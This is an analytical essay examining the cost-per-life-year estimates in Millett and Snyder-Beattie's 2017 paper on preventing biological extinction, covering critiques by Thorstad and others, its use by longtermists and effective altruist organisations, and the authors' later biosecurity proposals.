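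Toby Ord defends the assumption in a comment under Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. He accepts that if risk stays high, the value of reducing it falls from "overwhelming" to "large". But he thinks it is reasonable to assume humanity has the expected lifespan of a typical species, and he considers persistent high risk the more contentious assumption. He adds that uncertainty raises the expected lifespan. The nautilus has survived for 500 million years, so even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long would add 1.25 million years to humanity's expected future. That is more than the million years behind the 10^16 figure, though less than the 1.6 million in the paper's text. Another reader asked why persistent risk should be more contentious, and called this question central to the disagreement.

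### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If it is true, later dangers remove only part of the benefit of surviving this century.

One forum reader gave an example in which total extinction risk is 10% per century for three centuries and then zero, so the overall chance of extinction is 27.1%. Cutting biological risk from 1% to 0.99% in this century alone lowers that chance to 27.0919%, a reduction of 0.0081 percentage points, or about four-fifths of the 0.01-point cut.

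Thorstad's 20% gives a similar result. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for this century and the next two, then 1 in 10,000 per century. If humanity survives this century, it has an 80% chance of surviving each of the next two, and so a 64% chance of reaching the safer period. The expected future is 6.4 × 10^15 life-years, and the published costs rise by just over half. The table applies the same calculation to Model 3 with a one-century cut, counting this century as the first dangerous one.

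| Risk of extinction per century | Life-years expected after avoiding extinction now | Cost per life-year, Model 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 from the next century on | 10^16 | $18–$50 |
| 20% for 3 centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 6.4 × 10^15 | $28–$78 |
| 20% for 10 centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^15 | $130–$370 |
| 20% for 20 centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 × 10^14 | $1,200–$3,400 |
| 20% for 3 centuries, then 1% | 6.6 × 10^13 | $2,700–$7,600 |
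| 20% in every century | 5 × 10^12 | $35,000–$100,000 |

The dangerous period must therefore be short, and the later risk must be very low. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) derived both conditions and argued that they probably do not hold. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad replies that they do not explain how this would reduce risk by the necessary factor of hundreds or thousands.

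Thorstad thinks the best argument for the hypothesis comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which people spend more on safety as they grow richer and gain less from extra consumption. Under some conditions, risk then falls towards zero. He objects that consumption causes the risk in this model, while the danger of bioterrorism comes from technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

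Keeping risk low would also require the cooperation of every later generation. Ord agrees that people who work on existential risk often neglect this problem. He has suggested a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to a shrinking share of a fixed risk budget.

The hypothesis can matter even if it is uncertain. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, distinguishes dangers that recur every year, such as nuclear war, from dangers that accompany a single transition, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI. Treating a transition as a yearly risk understates the chance of long-term survival. The reply suggests a probability of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Engineered pandemics fit better with the recurring dangers, since people would still be able to make pathogens after the first dangerous century. The risk would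 fall only if defences improved faster than the means of attack.

Suppose that a 20% risk either lasts forever or is a time of perils, falling to 1 in 10,000 after three centuries. For the programme to cost $100 per life-year or less, the minimum probability of such a fall is between 0.1% and 8% on the survey model, and between 28% and 78% on Model 3. On Model 2, the minimum is 49% at the upper estimate of the risk, and no probability is high enough at the lower estimate. A 10% chance of such a fall would therefore be enough only on the survey model.

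The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog is much less worried in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). The blogger supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance that humanity would survive long enough to achieve it. Together these make preventing extinction 100 times less valuable, which the blogger considers unimportant because the future could contain 10^52 lives. But the blogger is defending a more ambitious longtermist argument, not Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate, which assumes only 10^16 life-years. With that figure, the same hundredfold loss raises Model 3's cost to between $1,800 and $5,000.

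Ord thinks it would be better to criticize the use of expected value. An average lifespan of a million years may come mostly from a small chance of an enormously long future, and he accepts that people might reasonably refuse to rank options by such averages.

### Why N and L cannot be estimated separately

Thorstad observed that riskier futures are shorter, which also affects the original formula. Ord wrote that he found this objection more interesting than the others and would have liked to see it developed.

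Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and biology is the only threat in both. In one, the risk is 2% per century forever, so humanity can expect to last 50 centuries. In the other, the risk is 0.01%, and humanity can expect to last 10,000. Averaging the two quantities separately gives a risk of about 1% and a future of about 5,000 centuries, and multiplying them gives an expected loss of about 50 centuries. But the expected loss in each world is only one century (2% of 50, or 0.01% of 10,000), so averaging separately overstates the loss fiftyfold.

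Separate estimates of N, L and R avoid this error if the three quantities are independent. Thorstad writes that such estimates give the right answer only if the product of the three never varies, which is stricter than necessary.

The error is largest for the paper's lowest cost estimates. Suppose that biological risk continues at each model's estimated level and that all other risks add 1 in 10,000 per century. The cost per life-year is then $25 to $30 under the survey model, $43 to $75 under Model 3, and $56 to $1,600 under Model 2. The survey model's lowest figure rises 200-fold, from 12.5 cents to $25, while Model 2's highest figure hardly changes. Most of the results are still below the $100 benchmark, but a high estimate of biological risk no longer makes the programme look extraordinarily cheap.

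If the danger is temporary, the problem mostly disappears, because a high risk this century is little evidence of how long the future after it would last.

### A shrinking population

The paper also assumes that there will always be 10 billion people. United Nations demographers, in *World Population Prospects 2024*, put the chance that the population will peak this century at 80%, compared with about 30% a decade earlier. Their central projection is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. IntelliNews, in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports a newer estimate of a peak of about 9 billion around 2056.

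Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, calculated how many people would be born if fertility then stayed low. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. If every country converged on the 2020 US rate of 1.66, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350. The exact rate makes little difference to the total, since long-run rates between 1.0 and 1.8 all give 20 to 30 billion future births, to the nearest 10 billion.

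At 80 years per life, that is about 2 × 10^12 life-years, 5,000 times fewer than in the paper, so every published cost per life-year rises by the same factor. The cost becomes $625 to $25,000 per life-year under the survey model and about $89,000 to $250,000 under Model 3, even if humanity faces no other extinction risk.

Geruso and Spears use the projection to show how quickly the population could become small enough to be vulnerable to some other disaster. They do not expect the decline to continue until the last couple has one child. They cite a forecast of a 90% chance that fertility stays below replacement until 2300, and they know of no country where fertility fell this low and then recovered for good.

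Thorstad considers two ways the decline in fertility might reverse. Groups with many children could become a larger share of the population, but fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, and children often do not copy their parents' family size. Technology could make raising children easier, but washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours did not stop the decline.

Still, a small chance of recovery greatly increases the expected future. If a 10% chance of reversal restored the full 10^16 life-years, L would fall only tenfold and Model 3's estimate would be about $180 to $500 per life-year. Ord similarly says that adding permanent population collapse to such estimates would not change their expected value much. But a return to replacement fertility would not be enough for his point to hold, because a population that stabilized at 100 million would live one-hundredth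 as many life-years as one of 10 billion over the same period.

Population models also raise the question of whether extinction is the only disaster with permanent effects. The usual argument is that survivors of a smaller catastrophe would have enough children to restore the population. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the working paper behind their 2025 chapter, challenge this with three standard models of fertility:

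- If social norms determine family size, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been.
- In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, survivors have more resources each and the population recovers.
- In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh the cost of children against their income. Fewer workers means higher wages, which makes time spent on children more expensive. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13%, but larger losses grow over time.

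They compare disasters by dividing the share of all present and future lives lost by the share of current lives lost. Extinction scores 1, and so does any disaster whose losses are permanent and proportional. A nuclear war that destroyed half of all people and half of all capital would score 1 even in the Barro-Becker model, because wages and wealth per person would stay the same. If governments already spend money where it saves the most current lives, an extra dollar does as much good preventing such a war as preventing extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubt that governments do this because they suspect that officials neglect improbable catastrophes, which would leave cheaper opportunities to prevent extinction.

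The cost per life-year of the paper's own programme depends heavily on the fertility model. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would kill about 0.6% of today's population. If the population never recovered, the pandemic would also remove 0.6% of future life-years, or about 6 × 10^13 of the paper's 10^16. Averting a fifth of that loss would cost 2 cents per life-year, less than any extinction estimate in the paper. This figure holds only if the victims would still have had children and the population stays 0.6% smaller for a million years. If the population recovers within a few generations, the cost rises to roughly $500 per life-year, the same as when only the victims are counted.

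## How the estimate has been used to rank causes

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) used Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures in *The case for strong longtermism* to argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. To support this, they look for ways of spending money that do far more expected good in the far future, from about a century on, than any charity can do before then. Their benchmark is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

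### From a risk estimate to 200 million lives

Greaves and MacAskill leave out Model 1, the conference survey, because of its flaws, and average the estimates from Models 2 and 3. They use the geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers' product) because the estimates span several orders of magnitude and this keeps the highest from dominating. The result is a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction over the next century. The $250 billion programme removes 1% of that risk, which lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 2.2 million.

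They do not show how they reduced each model's range to a single number. One method that fits is to take the geometric mean of Model 2's range (1 in 88,000), add together Model 3's risks from terrorism and war (1 in 5,300), and average the two results. The geometric mean of all four published endpoints is 1 in 32,500, so the choice of method matters little.

Each $100 of the $250 billion therefore lowers the chance of extinction by about 1.8 × 10^-16. Multiplying this by the expected number of future lives gives the lives saved. Greaves and MacAskill do this for three sizes of future:

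| Expected future lives | What the figure assumes | Lives saved per $100 | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Some chance of space settlement or digital minds | 180 million | 7 billion times as many |
| 10^18 | For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system | 180 | 7,000 times as many |
| 10^14 | Humanity stays on Earth for a million years | 0.018 | 0.7 times as many |

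They round the first figure, 180 million lives saved per $100, to 200 million. It is so large almost entirely because they assume 10^24 expected future lives. They consider that number cautious, because even a 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way would add 10^32 expected lives. If the risk of extinction were a million times lower than estimated, $100 would still save 180 lives, so someone who accepts their reasoning about the future hardly needs an estimate of biological risk.

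The last row is the closest to the original paper, which also assumes about 10 billion people on Earth for a million years or more. In this row, bednets are only slightly ahead of the programme. The programme overtakes them at about 1.4 × 10^14 future lives, and the 1.6 million years in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's text would be enough to reach that number. The programme is also ahead if the measure is life-years instead of lives. It costs about $55 per life-year, compared with about $80 for bednets if each person saved by a bednet lives another 50 years.

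With a future of this size, the ranking depends on the choice of risk model. At the survey's 2% risk, the programme would save 8 lives per $100, 320 times as many as bednets. But if the risk of extinction stayed high or the population shrank, it would save far fewer lives per dollar than bednets.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the pandemic example fails with 10^14 lives. They still think their wider argument succeeds with that number, but they rely on AI safety to support it, estimating 100 lives per $100. They base this estimate on their own judgement that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for such estimates.

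They also describe the pandemic calculation as very conservative, partly because $250 billion is "at the extreme upper end" of the expected cost, but that figure is near the middle of the World Bank's range. Their better reason is that the programme improves health systems in general, and one designed to prevent extinction might do more for the same money.

Thornley's *Summary* of the argument, published by the same Oxford institute, compares 200 million lives per $100 with 0.025. It leaves out the results for the two smaller futures, so its readers would not learn that the advantage disappears if humanity stays on Earth.

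### Use by effective altruist organizations

Effective Altruism New Zealand uses the full range of the 2017 results on its *Biosecurity* page, putting the cost of preventing and preparing for the next pandemic at $0.13 to $1,600 per quality-adjusted life-year. It compares this with $128 to $158 for GiveWell's top charities and concludes that reducing biological risk could be between 0.08 times ($128 ÷ $1,600) and 1,215 times ($158 ÷ $0.13) as cost-effective.

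Effective Altruism New Zealand calls these figures highly speculative. The top of the range comes entirely from the survey's 2% estimate. Without it, the lowest cost is $18 and the range shrinks to 0.08–9 times. The page also applies the range to "the next pandemic", although the costs are for preventing extinction.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, has relied on the estimate less over time. Gregory Lewis, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the older of its two reports, *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. He reproduces Models 2 and 3 and the $0.13 to $1,600 range as evidence that the problem is neglected and solvable, but warns that the models depend on an "extremely large leap of extrapolation".

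Lewis also pairs that price range with a risk reduction of 0.02 to 2 in a million, which is too small for the lower price. A cost of $0.13 requires the survey's 2% risk, and removing 1% of that risk is a reduction of 200 in a million. He himself estimates the chance of a human-caused biological catastrophe this century at around 1% or more, based on worrying developments in biotechnology and the lack of a long safety record. His estimate covers disasters that threaten civilization without causing extinction.

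80,000 Hours' current profile, *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, mentions the 2017 paper only in a footnote, as one of five earlier estimates. There, 80,000 Hours adds together Model 3's risks from terrorism and war to get about 0.02% per century. It prefers the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experienced forecasters and subject experts estimated the chance of extreme events. The groups' median estimates for extinction from biological causes by 2100 ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100. 80,000 Hours no longer quotes a cost per life-year, and its case for working on pandemics does not depend on the 2017 paper.

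### Does the case need distant generations?

Most policymakers answer to people alive today and in the near future, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie also calculated costs with a discount rate, which makes later costs and benefits count for less. A life-year a century from now counts for 37% of one today at a rate of 1% a year, and for less than 1% at a rate of 5%.

| Model | Cost per life-year at 1% | Cost per life-year at 5% |
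|---|---|---|
| 1 (survey) | $770–$30,000 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| 2 (laboratories) | $190,000–$9.7 million | $330,000–$16 million |
| 3 (wars and attacks) | $110,000–$310,000 | $190,000–$500,000 |

Only Model 1 stays below the $100,000 health-spending limit. Every cost in the table is roughly a constant divided by N, the chance of extinction per century. The constant is about $15 at a 1% discount rate and $26 at 5%, so the programme costs less than $100,000 only if the risk per century is above 0.015% at the lower rate or 0.026% at the higher one. Model 1's lowest risk figure is 0.05%, which is above both thresholds. The highest figures are 0.014% in Model 3, just below the lower threshold, and 0.008% in Model 2.

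Model 3's combined risk from terrorism and war, 0.019%, would pass the easier test at the 1% rate, where the cost is about $81,000. At the 5% rate, the cost is $137,000, which is still too high.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that prevention is cost-effective in the near term if the risk is above 0.0001 per year. That is about 1% per century, roughly 40 to 65 times higher than the threshold calculated from their own numbers. A risk of 0.0005 per century gives a cost of $52,000 per life-year at the 5% rate. If they meant 0.0001 per century, the threshold would be slightly too low, because the cost would be $150,000 to $260,000 per life-year.

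The 5% column may also be too favourable. Raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% increases the published costs by only about 70%. The published figures match, to within about 5%, a calculation that discounts a century of spending but counts the lost life-years as if extinction would otherwise happen today. If the spending and the risk were both spread evenly over the century and discounted at the same rate, Model 1's estimates would be $1,250 to $50,000 at 1% and $6,250 to $250,000 at 5%. The survey's lower figure would then fail at 5%.

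Even with a 1% discount rate, more than a third of the total benefit comes after the first century. A stricter test is to count only people alive now. With Ord's estimate of about 3% for engineered pandemics and a population of 8 billion, cutting the risk by 1% would save 2.4 million lives in expectation, at $104,000 each. That is 26 times the cost of saving a life with bednets. With Model 3's combined risk, the cost is about $16 million per life. Both costs are somewhat too low, because many people alive today will die of other causes before any catastrophe happens.

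Effective Altruism New Zealand also gives a much lower figure of around $1,000 per life saved. Even with Ord's high estimate of the risk, reaching that figure requires measures about 100 times as effective per dollar as the 2017 programme. Such measures may exist, since the programme was not aimed at extinction, but the 2017 paper contains no estimate for one. And $1,000 per life is only about four times better than bednets, which is a small advantage given how uncertain the figure is. Donors who give no weight to future people therefore have little reason to rank extinction risk far above global health, or above catastrophes that would kill billions without ending humanity.

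Governments pay much more to save a life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they estimate a risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. Their calculation then has four steps:

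1. A set of measures against all three dangers would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so this would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. The lowest value that the Department of Transportation puts on a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
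4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit our present evidence and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This reduction is about 5% of the risk in the coming decade. If the measures removed only 1% of the risk, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume for their health programme, the benefit would be about $120 billion and the measures would fail the test. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

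Their case for the pandemic measures alone is stronger because, as with the 2017 programme, pandemics of a familiar size are enough to justify the spending. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens once a century, preventing one in five is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

The argument about donors and the argument about governments are compatible. Reducing the probability of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at a cost of $80,000 each. That is an excellent price for a government that values each citizen's life at $7 million or more, but it is 20 times the cost of saving a life with bednets. If the reduction is 0.5 percentage points, each life costs $16,000 to save, which is still four times the cost with bednets.

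Shulman and Thornley also object to counting all future generations as benefits and then applying an ordinary health-spending limit, as they say Matheny's 2007 paper does. At $100,000 per life-year, a future of 10^16 life-years is worth $10^21, so a government should pay up to $1,000 trillion, several times the world's yearly output, to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. Voters would never accept this. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mostly avoid the problem because they compare only their discounted costs with the $100,000 limit.

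### What the authors proposed and what they did next

Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommended more research before anyone spends large sums on the problem "on the basis of unreliable evidence", and did not ask anyone to spend $250 billion based on their estimate. They suggested studying species that disease has driven extinct and the death tolls of past epidemics, modelling how epidemics spread, and having teams look for weaknesses in existing defences.

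To prepare for mobilizing a whole economy in the worst case, they proposed small experiments that could grow quickly. For example, a government could pay power or sanitation workers who avoid influenza for a year. For medicine, they favoured vaccine templates and other tools that researchers can adapt to a new pathogen, since an attacker might use several pathogens at once.

They gave special weight to preventing an arms race, and proposed increasing the staff who work on biological weapons by several orders of magnitude. The Biological Weapons Convention had a support staff of three, while the organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and a budget of about $77 million.

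Millett and Snyder-Beattie both continued to work on biological risk. In 2019 they wrote *Information hazards in biotechnology* with Lewis and two others, about the danger of spreading knowledge that people could misuse. Snyder-Beattie works at Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to its staff profile *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, he has directed more than $200 million in grants.

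In August 2025 Snyder-Beattie told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the chance of human extinction in our lifetimes from a biological catastrophe was 1% to 3%. This is close to the 2008 survey's 2% and far above the estimates from the models that he and Millett had called conservative. He proposed four lines of defence: protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and surfaces, early detection, and medical countermeasures. He now expects vaccines to arrive too late to be the first defence against a fast-spreading pathogen, and an attacker might design the pathogen to evade them.

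That possibility is why Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed, in 2017, a reduction of only 1%. Physical barriers avoid much of the difficulty, because a good mask blocks particles whatever pathogen they carry. Snyder-Beattie favours elastomeric respirators, reusable rubber-like masks that last about 20 years in storage. At $10 each, they would cost 50 cents per person per year. He estimates that philanthropists could buy 30 million for essential workers at a total cost of $150 million to $300 million.

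80,000 Hours reports a larger estimate, from the research group Blueprint Biosecurity, of about $50 billion to maintain a stockpile for essential workers worldwide for 20 years. That is $2.5 billion a year, the same as the 2017 programme. By the paper's formula, the stockpile would be more cost-effective than the programme if it removed more than 1% of the extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie's smaller stockpile, at $300 million over the same 20 years, would need to remove only 0.006% to match the programme, not counting the cost of storing and delivering the masks.

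Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that health workers dislike these masks because they look frightening and make it harder to talk, and that moisture builds up inside. The masks also protect only people who know they need to wear them, which is why his plan includes continuous genetic sequencing of wastewater to find pathogens that spread for a long time before anyone falls ill.
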